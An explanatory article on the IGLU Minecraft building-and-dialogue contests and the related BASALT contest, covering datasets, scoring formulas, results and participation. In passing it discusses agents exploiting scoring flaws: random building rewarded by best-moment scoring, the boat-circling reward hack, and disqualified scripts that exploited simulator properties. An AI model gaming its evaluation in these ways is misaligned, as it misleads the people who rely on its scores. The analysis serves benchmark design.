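IGLU took its game from the Minecraft Dialogue Corpus, which Anjali Narayan-Chen and colleagues published in 2019. The idea also owes something to the HCRC Map Task Corpus, a set of recorded conversations in which one person guides another along a route on a map. In the Minecraft version, two people talk through a chat window. The Architect can see the target structure and watch the Builder work, but cannot touch the blocks. The Builder moves around and places or breaks blocks. Both can type anything, including questions and corrections. *MDC-R* (2025), a later work on the corpus, counts 509 dialogues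 with 15,926 utterances, about 30 per game. Forty volunteers played the games over three weeks.

The building zone is 11 blocks long, 11 wide and 9 high, which gives 1,089 places to put a block. The Builder has 20 blocks in each of six colours: blue, red, green, orange, purple and yellow. There are 6,534 ways to place a single block in an empty zone and about 21 million ways to place two, so an agent can't learn the game by memorising structures.

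For the first contest, the organisers' proposal (Kiseleva and colleagues) was to add about 600 games to the corpus, with up to 200 new target structures each given to at least three pairs of players. They collected far fewer. Their retrospective reports 47 completed games with 871 utterances and a median length of 59 minutes, but *IDAT* (Mohanty, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2024), their later account of the data, reports 127 completed games, 811 utterances and a median of 16 minutes. Both report 126 clarifying questions and an average length of 19.32 words, so they almost certainly describe the same collection. The organisers may have cleaned the data differently the second time, but they don't explain the change.

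Many of the structures are awkward to build. Mohanty and colleagues labelled the 31 targets in this collection by hand, sometimes giving a structure several labels. In 27 of them, the Builder has to remove some blocks to finish. The simplest case is a floating block. A player can only attach a block to something already there, so the Builder has to put up a support, attach the block and then take the support away, even if the Architect never mentions a support. Twenty-five targets, many of them among those 27, are too tall to build from the ground, because the Builder can reach only three blocks away.

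In 2021, the silent Builder received a small image of its surroundings, a count of its blocks, the conversation so far, its position and a map of the blocks already in the zone. For training, the organisers replaced the human Architect with a queue of instructions from real dialogues, such as a request for a column five blocks tall near the middle. A separate model, trained to detect when the Builder had finished an instruction, triggered the next one.

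### How a program scores a structure

An Architect who asks for a row of blocks often doesn't care exactly where it goes. IGLU's program therefore slides the Builder's structure around the zone and rotates it in quarter turns, counts the blocks that match the target in each position, and keeps the highest count. The pseudocode for 2022 shifts the structure only horizontally, so a tower that starts one block too high doesn't get full marks. Mirror images don't count as matches either.

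In 2021, the Builder received a reward of +2 for an action that raised this best overlap and −2 for one that lowered it. If the overlap stayed the same, the reward was −1 for placing a block and +1 for removing one.

Take a target with three blue blocks in a row and a red block on top of one end. A Builder might play like this:

| Action | Best overlap | Reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places a blue block | 1 | +2 | 2 |
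| Places a second blue block next to it | 2 | +2 | 4 |
| Places a yellow block at the end of the row | 2 | −1 | 3 |
| Removes the yellow block | 2 | +1 | 4 |
| Places a blue block there instead | 3 | +2 | 6 |
| Places a red block on top of the middle one | 3 | −1 | 5 |

If the Builder had put the red block on either end, it would have earned 2 points and finished with 8. Either end works because the program can turn the row around.

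These rewards add up in a convenient way. If *m* is the best overlap and *n* is the number of blocks the Builder has standing, then its total at any moment is

$$\text{total reward} = 3m - n$$

In the last row of the table, that is 9 − 4 = 5. The total depends only on what is standing, so a Builder can't gain points by placing and removing the same block over and over, the way OpenAI's boat could by circling its lagoon. A temporary support lowers the total by 1 when the Builder places it, and removing it restores the point.

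The organisers ranked the 2021 Builders by completion rate, which is 1 minus the "normalised" number of places where the finished structure differs from the target. They don't say what they divided by. It can't have been all 1,089 places in the zone, because an agent that did nothing would then score over 99 percent on the four-block target, but the winner scored 36.5 percent.

For 2022 they switched to the F1 score, a standard measure that combines precision (the share of the Builder's blocks that are right) and recall (the share of the target that the Builder has built). With *T* as the number of blocks in the target, it works out as

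$$F_1 = \frac{2m}{n + T}$$

They also simplified the reward to the change in overlap, so the total is now just *m*. Here is how several attempts at the four-block target would fare:

| Finished structure | Overlap *m* | Blocks placed *n* | 2021 total reward | 2022 total reward | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly right | 4 | 4 | 8 | 4 | 1.00 |
| Red block on the middle | 3 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 0.75 |
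| Two blue blocks only | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 0.67 |
| Exactly right, plus four stray yellow blocks | 4 | 8 | 4 | 4 | 0.67 |

The last row shows a weakness in the 2022 reward. An agent trained only on it is not penalized for leaving stray blocks, although they lower its F1 score in the contest. Entrants could design their own reward, and the winning team did.

The two papers on the 2022 contest describe its F1 score differently. In the design paper, Kiseleva and colleagues compare the whole finished structure with the whole target. In the retrospective, they compare only the blocks that the Builder added or removed with those it should have added or removed. The difference matters because the 2022 Builder started from a half-built structure. Suppose 20 blocks are standing and the instruction asks for four more. A Builder that does nothing scores 0.91 on the whole structure but 0 on the changes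 alone. The retrospective's version is the better test of whether the Builder followed the instruction. It also weights each instruction by the number of blocks it changes, so one nine-block instruction counts as much as nine one-block instructions.

### Why random building won in 2021

Two teams won prizes for their Builders in the first contest. The winner, Hybrid Intelligence, entered an agent that acted at random, including when placing blocks, but used the conversation to choose their colours. A classifier listed the colours mentioned in the conversation. Whenever the agent picked a new block, it usually chose one of those colours, and occasionally any of the six. If the Architect mentions only red, this agent picks the right colour nearly every time, while a fully random one picks it one time in six.

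The second team, NeuroAI, tried to solve the whole problem. It trained one network to predict the target structure from the conversation and another to compress the images from the game. A third network used both outputs to choose its actions, and practised on a series of building tasks. In their retrospective, Kiseleva and colleagues report a completion rate of 0.365 for Hybrid Intelligence and 0.34 for NeuroAI.

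The 2021 score counted only the best moment of each attempt, which favoured random behaviour. An agent that kept placing and breaking blocks passed through many different structures, and its worst ones did not lower its score. The organisers corrected this flaw a year later.

If the instruction asks for one block and a random agent's structure has a 5 percent chance of being right at any given moment, scoring the best of 30 independent moments gives the agent a 79 percent chance of full marks. A Builder that reads the instruction, places one block and stops has only one chance to be right. When the organisers switched to scoring the final structure in 2022, they also added an action that lets the Builder end the attempt, because otherwise the score would depend on what was standing when time ran out.

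Kiseleva and colleagues didn't say that the flaw decided the 2021 ranking, and some evidence suggests it didn't. After the contest, three judges compared videos of the two agents responding to the same instructions, without knowing which agent was which. The judges, too, preferred Hybrid Intelligence, the random agent with the right colours, to the trained one, giving it 88 percent of their votes.

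The vote shows only that one agent looked better than the other, not that either was good. The judges also watched the whole attempt on video, so an agent could have impressed them with a block that it later broke. Their agreement was moderate at best. The organisers report 0.56 as "Krippendorff's disagreement score", which may mean Krippendorff's alpha, the measure of agreement used in *PlaySuite*. They had planned a stronger test, in which a real player would build something with each agent and then rate the agent.

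The trained Builders that the organisers supplied in 2021 didn't have to understand language, because each one learned to build a single target. The best of them placed about 12 blocks correctly on an 18-block structure, after 20 million training steps with one algorithm or 2 million with another. Simpler versions that worked from the map of blocks could build only the easiest targets, such as an L made of five blocks. Entrants who started from this code still had to find a way for the agent to turn the Architect's words into a structure it had never practised.

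### The Architect track

Teams in 2021 could also build an Architect, which received the target, the half-built structure and the conversation so far, and had to write the next message. The organisers scored it on how similar its message was to the one the human Architect had typed at that point in the recorded game. They used BLEU, a machine-translation measure that counts the words and short phrases two texts share, and also checked for important words such as colours and directions.

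The organisers' baseline, from Narayan-Chen and colleagues, is a recurrent network that reads the conversation and writes a reply. The better version also receives counts of the blocks that the Builder still has to place or remove, both for the whole zone and for small cubes within it. With these counts, it produced 28.7 percent of the colour words that the human Architects had used, compared with 17.0 percent without them. The figure for position words stayed at around 9 percent. The version with the counts had a BLEU score of 15.7 out of 100 for single words and 2.9 once the measure included phrases of up to four words.

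No team beat this baseline, which is a poor result, but BLEU was also a bad way to judge an Architect. If the human typed "now put a red one on the left end" and the agent writes "add a red block above the first blue block", the agent may have given a good instruction and still get a low BLEU score. The organisers had planned a better test, in which people would build from the Architects' messages and rate how natural and accurate the messages were, but their retrospective reports human judgements only for the Builders. In 2022 they dropped the track and made the language task about clarifying questions.

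### A faster game and a better baseline

The organisers wrote the stripped-down game for the second contest in plain Python. It runs at 17,000 steps a second if the agent uses only the map of blocks, and 4,000 if it also draws images, compared with about 200 for the old version. The new baseline trained for a billion steps, which took 15 hours on a machine with one graphics processor. At the old speed it would have taken about 58 days.

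The organisers also changed how they collected instructions. In the original game, two people had to finish a whole structure together. Now one person started from a half-built structure, added to it freely for a minute and then wrote an instruction describing what they had done, which someone else tried to follow. This produced 8,136 pairs of instructions and actions, far more than the year before. The target was now whatever the first person had built, rather than a picture given to the Architect to describe.

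The baseline Builder had three parts. Given the message "stack four yellow blocks, one atop the other", it worked like this:

1. A language model called T5, which the organisers had trained further for this purpose, turned the message into simple commands: put down a yellow block, put another above it, and so on. A small program converted the commands into positions and colours.
2. A fixed rule put the blocks in order, from bottom to top and left to right.
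3. A network trained by reinforcement learning moved the agent and placed or removed one block at a time.

The organisers rewarded this last network for getting close. A block in the right place earned 1 point, and a block one step away earned 0.25. Beyond three steps the reward became negative. They added half a point for a correct block placed under the agent's feet, which taught it to climb as it built and made it better at building tall structures.

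They tested the building part separately by giving it the target directly, so it didn't have to understand instructions, which a person might have worded badly. The targets were random, compact structures. The building part placed or removed the requested block in almost 90 percent of attempts, but completed only 25 percent of the structures. If each step succeeds 90 percent of the time and the failures are independent, a Builder has a 25 percent chance of getting through 13 steps without a mistake.

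### The 2022 results

The retrospective by Kiseleva and colleagues gives the results for the three prize-winning Builders and the baseline:

| Team | F1 | Precision | Recall | Average length of attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Happy Iglu | 0.254 | 0.331 | 0.264 | 391 |
| FelipeB | 0.178 | 0.335 | 0.153 | 283 |
| Chuang | 0.156 | 0.303 | 0.138 | 294 |
| *Baseline* | 0.150 | 0.256 | 0.134 | 281 |

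A Builder scores an F1 of 0.25 if an instruction calls for eight blocks and it places eight but gets only two right, so the winners were a long way from following instructions reliably. Their results can hardly be compared with those from 2021, because the organisers had changed the score, the data and the starting position. The baseline and the two runners-up had precision about twice their recall, so they mostly failed by leaving blocks out. Happy Iglu's agent built more, and its attempts lasted longer.

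Happy Iglu, whose members came from the Korean company Kakao Brain, was the only one of the three to replace the baseline's design. Its single network received the game image, a numerical summary of the instruction from a language model, and a few hand-designed features. The network had a memory of earlier steps and learned everything else through practice. The team's reward included the F1 score and some penalties. During training, a second network that estimated how well the agent was doing also received the target. IGLU permitted this because it allowed any information from the game during training and restricted only what the agent could use in the contest. BASALT had banned the game's internal data in both.

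FelipeB kept the baseline's building part and replaced T5 with PEGASUS, a language model trained to write summaries. The BLEU score of its commands rose from 0.3 to 0.95, but the F1 score of the whole Builder rose only from 0.15 to 0.178. The 0.95 probably overstates how well the model handled new instructions, because the team had mixed altered copies of some training examples into its validation data. The scores therefore don't show that the language problem was solved and that the agent just couldn't build.

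Chuang treated the target as a short video, with the layers of the structure as its frames, and used a video-generating model to produce all the blocks at once. The team hoped this would keep the parts of a structure consistent with each other. The model did better than T5 in the team's own tests, but on the organisers' hidden instructions its gain over T5 was only 0.006.

The organisers disqualified two other entries that had replaced the trained building network with a script. The script walked the agent into a corner of the zone and then placed the blocks with a fixed series of moves, without looking at the game again. KAIROS's scripts in BASALT had trouble because the agent lost track of its position whenever it bumped into something. In IGLU, the script bumped the agent into the edge on purpose to establish its exact position. The draft rules had allowed hand-written agents, but the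 final rules prohibited using special properties of the simulator. The retrospective doesn't report these two entries' scores. They would have been useful because, with a reliable script doing the building, most of the remaining mistakes would have come from misunderstanding the instructions.

AIcrowd's contest page, *NeurIPS 2022 IGLU Challenge*, offered $4,000 for first place in each of two tracks, building and clarifying questions. FelipeB is first on its overall leaderboard with 5 points, probably the sum of the team's ranks, second in building and third in questions. The page also promised that people would work with the best Builders, partly to check whether the automatic scores matched people's opinions of the Builders. The retrospective has no results from this test. Mohanty and colleagues later released records of 45 pairs of games in which people compared agents, and wrote that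 scores had been poor in both the automatic and the human evaluations.

### Language models as Builders

Large language models changed the first part of the problem, which is working out from a message which blocks the Architect wants. Madge and Poesio (2024), in *Large Language Models as Minecraft Agents*, gave several of them IGLU's instructions and a description of the grid, and asked for a list of positions and colours. The program put the blocks into the world directly, so no agent had to walk anywhere. On IGLU's own test of the language part, they got these results:

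| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 37.6% |
| GPT-3.5 | 34.4% |
| *IGLU baseline* | 27.1% |
| Llama2-70b | 23.9% |
| Llama2-13b | 15.0% |
| Vicuna-13b | 6.3% |

GPT-4's lead over the baseline is impressive, since the baseline had trained on this kind of data and GPT-4 had only a written prompt. But GPT-4 still got more than 60 percent wrong, even though it didn't have to move an agent. Part of the gap between models came from formatting. The smaller ones often didn't produce the list in the form the program required, and Madge and Poesio threw out invalid answers. All of these models are several generations old by 2026, so the table is a poor guide to what current ones could do.

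Some of the wrong answers may have been reasonable. "Put a red block next to the blue one" lets the Builder choose a side, but a test that accepts only one position marks the others wrong. *Nebula* (2024) makes this criticism of the usual score for the Minecraft Dialogue Corpus, which compares exact positions, and proposes scoring relative position instead. IGLU's shifting and turning helps when an instruction doesn't say where to start, but not when it leaves open where one block goes relative to another.

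Even on the exact-position score, *Nebula*'s language model doubled the result of the 2020 system by Jayannavar and colleagues when predicting the Builder's actions from the original dialogues. *Retrieval-Augmented Code Generation for Situated Action Generation* (Chalamalasetti, Hakimov and Schlangen, 2024) also beat earlier systems on the same game, using models that write the Builder's actions as code from a few examples in the prompt. Neither system has to navigate the zone and press the right keys, as an IGLU Builder must.

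Volovikova, Skrynnik and colleagues (2024), several of whom had helped to organise IGLU, kept both halves of the task in *Instruction Following with Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning in Virtual Environments*. Like the 2022 baseline, their system, IGOR, uses a language model to list the blocks and a trained agent to place them one by one. They report that it outperforms all three prize-winning Builders on F1.

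IGOR's changes to the training data help show what had been going wrong. Many instructions don't specify where the first block should go, so a model can't learn to predict its exact position from the text. IGOR therefore moved every structure so that its first block sat in the centre. It had only 109 instructions for training, so it also changed the blocks in some examples and used ChatGPT to rewrite the instructions to match. As the building agent learned, IGOR adjusted its practice tasks to give it more time on the ones it was failing. The test set had only 41 instructions, and IGOR could draw on two more years of language models than the contest entries could.

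Newer work mostly tests language models on larger or more complicated structures. *CRAFT* (2026) divides the Architect's job among several "Directors", who guide one Builder in making structures of 21 to 25 blocks in 20 turns. The Directors can see the earlier discussion, but the Builder sees only their latest messages. *MineCEraft* (2026) sets construction tasks in the real game, where a language model plans the building and then writes code that calls ready-made skills for common actions. A program grades the result from a log of the blocks the agent placed and removed.

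## When an IGLU agent should ask a question

IGLU's Builders had to act on whatever the Architect typed, even if it could mean two things. In their 2021 proposal, Kiseleva and colleagues listed a task for a Builder that could ask questions, but postponed it as too difficult. The 2022 contest brought questions back in a separate language track, in which no agent moved or placed a block. Each entrant's program received an instruction and the half-built structure it referred to, and had to decide whether the instruction needed clarifying and, if so, which question to ask. On the contest's main page, AIcrowd gives the example of an Architect who types "Help me build a house" and a Builder who asks what material to use or where the house should go.

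### Instructions that somebody found unclear

The 2021 games produced only 126 questions. For 2022 the organisers gathered more, using the short instructions that people wrote for the building track. The person who received an instruction either carried it out or marked it as unclear and typed a question (Mohanty, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2022, *Collecting Interactive Multi-modal Datasets for Grounded Language Understanding*). The organisers threw out any "unclear" mark that came without a question, and blocked people who kept sending in similar questions.

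The organisers paid 230 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk $15 an hour to write and read the instructions. Each writer had to state which side of the structure they were looking from, and the software gave the reader the same view, so "left" meant the same thing to both.

The readers marked 1,056 of the 8,136 instructions (13 percent) as unclear. One was "Place four blocks to the east of the highest block, horizontally," and the reader asked, "Which color blocks?" The sentence alone is enough to show that the color is missing. Another instruction was to destroy the three stacked red blocks on the east side and replace them with blue ones. The stack had four red blocks, so the reader asked which three to destroy. A program that reads only the text can't detect this problem.

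Most of the questions were about colour, direction, the number of blocks, or which of the existing blocks to change.

People also disagreed about which instructions were unclear. Mohanty and colleagues (2024) had three people relabel 100 of the instructions and found "fair" agreement, which usually means about 0.2 to 0.4 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. One reader may assume that the four blocks should match the highest block and build them, while another stops to ask. This probably limited how well any program could do, because entrants had to predict the decision of whichever reader happened to get the instruction.

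### Scoring the decision and the question

The 2022 proposal by Kiseleva and colleagues planned to use precision, recall, F1 and accuracy to score how well programs decided when to ask. Programs would also write their own questions, which the organisers would compare with the human ones using BLEU (the word-overlap score from the 2021 Architect track) and a measure of similarity in meaning. The organisers kept F1 for the decision but dropped the written questions. The track's AIcrowd page and the retrospective agree on the final scoring.

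The organisers scored the decision whether to ask a question by macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for clear and unclear instructions. In the test part of the dataset, 1,129 of 1,293 instructions were clear, so a program that never asked would be right 87 percent of the time. But its macro F1 would be only 0.47, because its F1 would be 0.93 on the clear instructions and 0 on the unclear ones.

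For the question, a program received a pool of questions that people had written and had to put them in order, with the most suitable first. Its score was the mean reciprocal rank:

$$\text{MRR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{1}{r_i}$$

Here *N* is the number of unclear instructions and $r_i$ is the rank the program gave to the question the reader actually asked about instruction *i*. First place scores 1, second place 0.5 and fifth place 0.2. A program that ranks the right question first half the time and fifth the other half has an MRR of 0.6. In the final results, a question ranked below 20th scored 0.

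Mohanty and colleagues explain that they switched to ranking partly because an instruction may have several good clarifying questions, which makes it hard to score questions that a program writes itself. The problem remains with ranking, because only one question in the pool counted as right for each instruction. If that question was "Which color blocks?" and a program ranked it second, behind "What colour should the blocks be?", the program would lose half its credit, although a Builder would learn the same thing from either.

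The organisers also didn't want teams to spend time on tiny improvements in F1, so they rounded each F1 score down to the bottom of one of seven ranges. Any score from 0.75 to 0.85, for example, counted as 0.75. Teams in the same range were ranked by MRR.

### Who won, and how

In their retrospective, Kiseleva and colleagues give these results:

| Team | What to ask (MRR) | When to ask (F1) |
|---|---|---|
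| craftsmanfly | 0.596 | 0.751 |
| try1try | 0.592 | 0.766 |
| FelipeB | 0.550 | 0.761 |
| *Baseline* | 0.341 | 0.732 |

The baseline used BERT, a language model, to label instructions as clear or unclear. It ranked the questions with BM25, an old search-engine formula that scores two texts by the words they share and gives rare words more weight.

Craftsmanfly won because F1 scores were rounded. Its F1 was the lowest of the three winners', and a score 0.002 lower would have put it in the same range as the baseline. But all three scores counted as 0.75, so craftsmanfly's lead of 0.004 in MRR was enough to win.

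The top F1 scores were very close. *When and What to Ask Through World States and Text Instructions* (Shi, Ramos and colleagues, 2023) lists seven teams, including its authors' own, between 0.751 and 0.766. No team reached the next range, which started at 0.85.

A program can have a macro F1 of 0.75 and still miss many of the unclear instructions. Suppose it flags 164 of the 1,293 test instructions as unclear, which is the correct number, but only 93 of them really are. Its macro F1 is 0.752, but it has missed 71 of the 164 unclear instructions (43 percent) and asked 71 questions that the readers would not have asked.

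Nineteen teams beat the baseline at deciding when to ask a question, but only ten beat it at choosing which question to ask. Kiseleva and colleagues conclude that choosing is harder. However, the best team improved F1 for deciding when to ask by 0.034 and MRR for choosing the question by 0.255, which suggests that choosing had much more room for improvement. Low agreement between readers may explain why so many teams ended up with about the same F1.

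The winning teams based their programs on language models, but also gave them the half-built structure as input. Some described it in text by adding the colours and numbers of blocks to the instruction, and a few used a network that processes the three-dimensional grid directly. Because data was limited, the teams created more examples by replacing words with synonyms or swapping one colour for another. Several also added small disturbances to the inputs during training, which makes it harder for a model to memorise its examples.

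Shi and colleagues used the grid too, in a model that links words in the conversation to positions in the structure. They adapted the model from *Learning to Execute Actions or Ask Clarification Questions* (2022), an earlier paper by two of them. That paper sorted everything the Builders typed in the Minecraft Dialogue Corpus into eight types and found that deciding when to ask was still difficult.

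Newer methods did not help the team choose the question. A neural search model scored a mean reciprocal rank (MRR) of 0.22, and BM25 followed by a neural model that reordered its results scored 0.31. Their best result, 0.39, came from BM25 alone, with some text cleanup and a rule that ranked questions sharing no words with the instruction by length, shortest first. The team reasoned that short questions are more general and so more likely to fit. They did not know why the simple method did best, and their score was well below the winners'.

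### When a question pays for itself

The track's labels show whether a reader asked, but not whether asking was a good idea. That depends on how sure the Builder is, how bad a wrong guess would be and how much trouble a question causes.

Suppose the Architect types "put a red block on the end of the row", and the row has two ends. From the conversation so far, the Builder thinks there is a 0.6 chance that the Architect means the left end and a 0.4 chance that it is the right. It scores 1 for building the right thing and 0 otherwise, and a question costs 0.1 because it takes up the Architect's time. The Builder has two options:

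- Guess the left end. The expected score is 0.6.
- Ask, then build what the Architect says. The score is 1 − 0.1 = 0.9.

Asking is better by 0.3. More generally, if *p* is the probability of the likeliest reading and *c* is the cost of a question, the Builder should ask when

$$1 - c > p$$

With a cost of 0.1, it should ask whenever it is less than 90 percent sure. If it is 95 percent sure, it should build. (An agent playing an assistance game would make this calculation itself, instead of copying when people ask.)

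IGLU's building score changes the answer, because it gives partial credit. Suppose the instruction calls for four blocks and the two readings differ only in where the last one goes. Building the wrong version then earns an F1 of 0.75 instead of 0. Guessing has an expected score of 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.9, the same as asking.

Asking also helps less when the Builder is less skilled. If it builds what it intends only a fraction *s* of the time, then guessing earns 0.6*s* and asking earns *s* − 0.1, so asking is better only if *s* is above 0.25. The building part of the organisers' 2022 baseline completed 25 percent of its structures when it was given the exact target, so asking would have earned the same as guessing. Those were whole structures, and it would do better on an instruction for a single block.

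The example also shows a weakness of F1 as a score for deciding when to ask: it gives needless and missed questions the same weight, although a needless question loses 0.1 points here and a missed one loses 0.3. If every unclear instruction were like the red block on the row, the imaginary program that missed 71 unclear instructions and asked 71 needless questions would lose 28.4 points compared with a program that always decides correctly. The missed questions account for 21.3 of those points and the needless ones for 7.1. Never asking would lose 49.2 points and always asking would lose 112.9. So the imaginary program is worth having, but a version that asked a bit more often might well be better for the Architect even if its F1 were lower.

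### Likeness to human questions

The track measured how closely a program matched people in when they asked questions and what they asked. It couldn't measure whether the answers led to better structures, because nobody had put the questions to the people who wrote the instructions, so the dataset contained no answers. According to AIcrowd's description of the files, each row held an instruction, a label for whether it was clear, the reader's question and the pool of questions to be ranked.

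Shi and colleagues used a shortest-first rule, which probably helps to find the question that a person typed. But a Builder looking at a stack of four red blocks needs to know which three to remove, and it may not learn that by asking a short, general question.

The organisers hoped that teams' solutions to the two tracks could be combined into one interactive agent, but the retrospective doesn't report one. FelipeB won prizes in both tracks, though Happy Iglu, the best team at building, was not among the leaders at asking. On an interim AIcrowd leaderboard, the entry with Happy Iglu's building score of 0.254 was 30th in the language track.

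### Did asking improve the building?

In *Improving Grounded Language Understanding in a Collaborative Environment by Interacting with Agents*, Mehta, Teruel and colleagues (2023) tested what the contest had left out. They used IGLU's dialogues without the three-dimensional world. Their Builder was BART, a fairly small language model, which read the conversation and a written description of the grid, then wrote where the blocks should go in phrases such as "2 left 1 up 3 higher".

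They first tried giving the model four kinds of help, each in a short sentence that a program filled in from the correct answer. Two came with the instruction and gave either the region where a block belonged or the number of blocks to place. The other two came after the model's first attempt and gave either the direction to move its blocks or the number it had got wrong.

The model then had to detect when it needed help. For each kind of help, a separate model predicted what the help would be, and the Builder tried out each prediction. If a prediction greatly increased the number of blocks the Builder placed, the program treated this as a sign of confusion and asked a question on that subject, such as which quadrant the block belonged in. The program then received a correct answer.

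The reward here is the number of blocks that match the target after shifting and turning. The average target had 3.4 blocks. Distance measures how far the placed blocks are from the nearest target blocks, with a penalty for placing the wrong number of blocks, so lower is better.

| Builder | Reward | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 1.26 | 12.64 |
| Told the number of blocks | 1.32 | 18.93 |
| Told the region | 1.39 | 11.64 |
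| Told how many blocks were wrong | 1.46 | 16.18 |
| Told which direction to move | 1.66 | 11.66 |
| Asked its own questions | 1.29 | 13.07 |
| Guessed the direction for itself | 1.74 | 5.10 |

Asking questions raised the reward by 0.03 and made the distance slightly worse. Mehta and colleagues describe this as an improvement, but the reward for individual instructions had a standard deviation of about 1.5, so the gain is too small to mean much. They acknowledge that the model can't always tell when it needs help. The answers it received were correct, so the problem must have been in when it asked, what it asked, or how it used the answers.

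The model did best with its own guesses about direction, better even than with the true direction. This is puzzling because the guesses were right only 30 percent of the time on the test set, and picking at random among the four directions would be right about 25 percent of the time. Mehta and colleagues suggest that a wrong guess did little harm because the first attempt was probably wrong as well. That may be so, but it doesn't explain why such inaccurate guesses helped so much. The benefit may have had little to do with which direction the model guessed.

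Of the kinds of correct help, the two given after the first attempt raised the reward most. An Architect can often correct a misplaced block more easily than answer a question about a structure that doesn't exist yet. When mistakes are easy to undo, a Builder might do better to build its best guess and let the Architect react.

Mohanty and colleagues had Mechanical Turk workers play the same building task with two of the contest's Builders and say which was better, without knowing which agent was which. Happy Iglu's Builder won 17 of its 30 comparisons, the baseline 15 of 28 and FelipeB's 13 of 32. They see some agreement with the automatic scores, but FelipeB's Builder had beaten the baseline on F1 and came last here. The differences are also small, and an agent no better than its rivals would win at least 17 of 30 comparisons about 29 percent of the time.

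None of the agents completed the tasks or met people's expectations. The workers complained that the agents did not respond to commands, placed blocks imprecisely and did not follow instructions. When an agent made a mistake, the workers tended to type a more specific instruction. The Builders in the 2022 building track received all their instructions before they started, so their F1 scores did not measure how well they could take a correction.

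## Why few teams entered and fewer tried new methods

Few teams in either contest reached the stage where people judged their agents. BASALT ranked ten teams in 2021 and eleven in 2022, and IGLU's human judges compared the Builders of two teams each year. BASALT's organisers received fewer submissions in 2021 than they had expected.

### The figures

The table includes the 2021 MineRL Diamond contest, which BASALT's organisers call their sister competition. Neither the Diamond organisers' reports nor those for IGLU 2021 give the number of teams.

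| Contest | People registered | Teams | Submissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| MineRL Diamond 2021 | about 450 | | 1,190 |
| BASALT 2021 | about 300, or 358 | 37 | 271 |
| BASALT 2022 | 446 | 63 | 504 |
| IGLU 2021 | 37 | | 96 |
| IGLU 2022 | 398 | 54 | 1,078 |

Shah and colleagues report about 300 registrations for BASALT 2021, but Milani and colleagues, writing a year later, report 358 and don't explain the difference. People may have kept registering after the first count. Something similar seems to have happened with IGLU 2022. Kiseleva and colleagues report 398 participants, but a counter on AIcrowd's contest page, which appears to show the same thing, has reached 447.

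At least 136 of the 358 people who registered for BASALT in 2021 were not on a team, since there were only 37 teams and AIcrowd allowed up to six people on each. Ten teams entered agents for all four tasks. Only about five used their own methods, and the rest modified or extended the organisers' behavioural-cloning code.

BASALT had two thirds as many registrants as the Diamond contest but less than a quarter as many submissions, an average of 0.9 per registrant compared with 2.6. Lack of publicity can't explain the lower submission rate, because registrants had already heard of the contest. The organisers had advertised it on Berkeley's AI research blog, Twitter and Hacker News, and the news site VentureBeat and the YouTuber Yannic Kilcher had covered it.

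The comparison is a bit unfair to BASALT, though, because the Diamond contest was in its third year and its organisers had just added an easier track and more tutorials, which Kanervisto et al. credit with raising the number of submissions. In its first year, 2019, the Diamond contest had 662 submissions from more than 1,000 registrants, or at most 0.66 each. By that standard BASALT's entrants were fairly active, and its problem was that it had so few of them.

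### Four suspected causes

Shah and colleagues suspect four causes, based on participants' comments and their own experience of running the contest, but they admit that the exact causes are hard to know.

The submission system was difficult to use, particularly because entrants had to upload a separate agent for each of the four tasks. Some also found the contest's landing page confusing. These problems would help explain why so many registrants never finished. But the trouble continued in 2022, when both contests grew. On AIcrowd's forum for the NeurIPS 2022 BASALT contest, a thread about evaluations that timed out was still active on 2 November, the day before the organisers asked teams to choose their final submissions. IGLU's entrants reported similar problems on its AIcrowd forum that autumn, including failed runs that left no log to show what had gone wrong, but they still made more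 than a thousand submissions.

The second suspected cause is the lack of a reward function, which left teams unable to tell whether a change had helped without asking human judges. Diamond entrants could run the agent and read the score. Suppose a BASALT team has improved its waterfall agent so that judges who pick a winner choose the new version 60 percent of the time. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting this, at the usual 5 percent risk of a false alarm, the team needs about 190 comparisons with a winner. In 2022, 37 percent of comparisons ended in a draw, so the team would have to show judges about 300 pairs of videos. In BEDD, Milani and colleagues report 273 hours of work for 3,049 comparisons, or 5.4 minutes each. At that rate, checking one change to one agent would take 27 hours. Even at a minute per pair, it would take five hours.

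This probably discouraged new methods more than anything else on the list. A team that adjusted the organisers' cloned agent could start from working code, while a team that wanted to learn from comparisons had to collect them, train a reward model and then find judges again to see whether the method had worked. NotYourRL ran out of time while collecting comparisons.

IGLU had an automatic score from the start, but its first contest still drew only 37 people. Its game was slow, and none of the Builders the organisers supplied could follow an instruction.

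The third possible cause is the public leaderboard, which was based on too few comparisons to rank teams reliably. The final ranking was completely different. Before the deadline, visitors to the contest website and the entrants themselves judged the submissions. To encourage judging, AIcrowd held a lottery for five $100 prizes, with one entry per comparison. At least two of the five winners were competitors, Edmund Mills of team obsidian and Chan Jun Shern of NotYourRL. Nobody has reported that rivals judged unfairly, but AIcrowd had planned for the possibility, and only paid contractors who were not competing could judge the final round.

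A bad leaderboard can lead a team to drop a good idea or keep a poor one. It can't explain why registrants never submitted anything, since teams had no rank until they submitted an agent.

Finally, even FindCave, the easiest task, was hard. The best agents clearly beat the baseline on it but fell far short of human players. In the Diamond contest, an agent that obtained only the first item in the chain scored a point, so its makers knew they were making progress. A BASALT agent that wandered past three caves had probably also learned something, but its makers had to judge that for themselves. Any team discouraged by FindCave still faced three harder tasks.

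### What changed in 2022

The second BASALT contest was a partial test of these explanations, because the organisers addressed several of them at once. For beginners, they added the introductory diamond shovel track, which had a reward function and did not require teams to submit training code. They ran each agent 20 times and counted only its best attempt. They say they did not intend the track as a serious competition, and it carried no prizes for the top scores.

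Entrants could do well in the contest by changing an existing model very little. One of OpenAI's released VPT models obtained a diamond in 20 percent of attempts. If it did equally well in the contest, it would have about a 99 percent chance of obtaining at least one diamond in 20 attempts, though it would still have to craft the shovel.

For the four main tasks, the organisers replaced the public voting with their own quick grades. According to AIcrowd's *NeurIPS 2022* rules, an organiser watched one recording per task and gave it 1 to 5 points, where 1 meant no better than random play, 2 meant as good as the baseline and 5 meant human level. A team's score was the average over the four tasks. The grades gave entrants some idea of where they stood, but one recording is a small sample. Suppose an agent deserves a 4 on half its attempts at each task and a 2 on the rest. If a team uploads it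 twice, there is a 29 percent chance that the two scores will differ by at least one point, a third of the gap between the baseline and human level.

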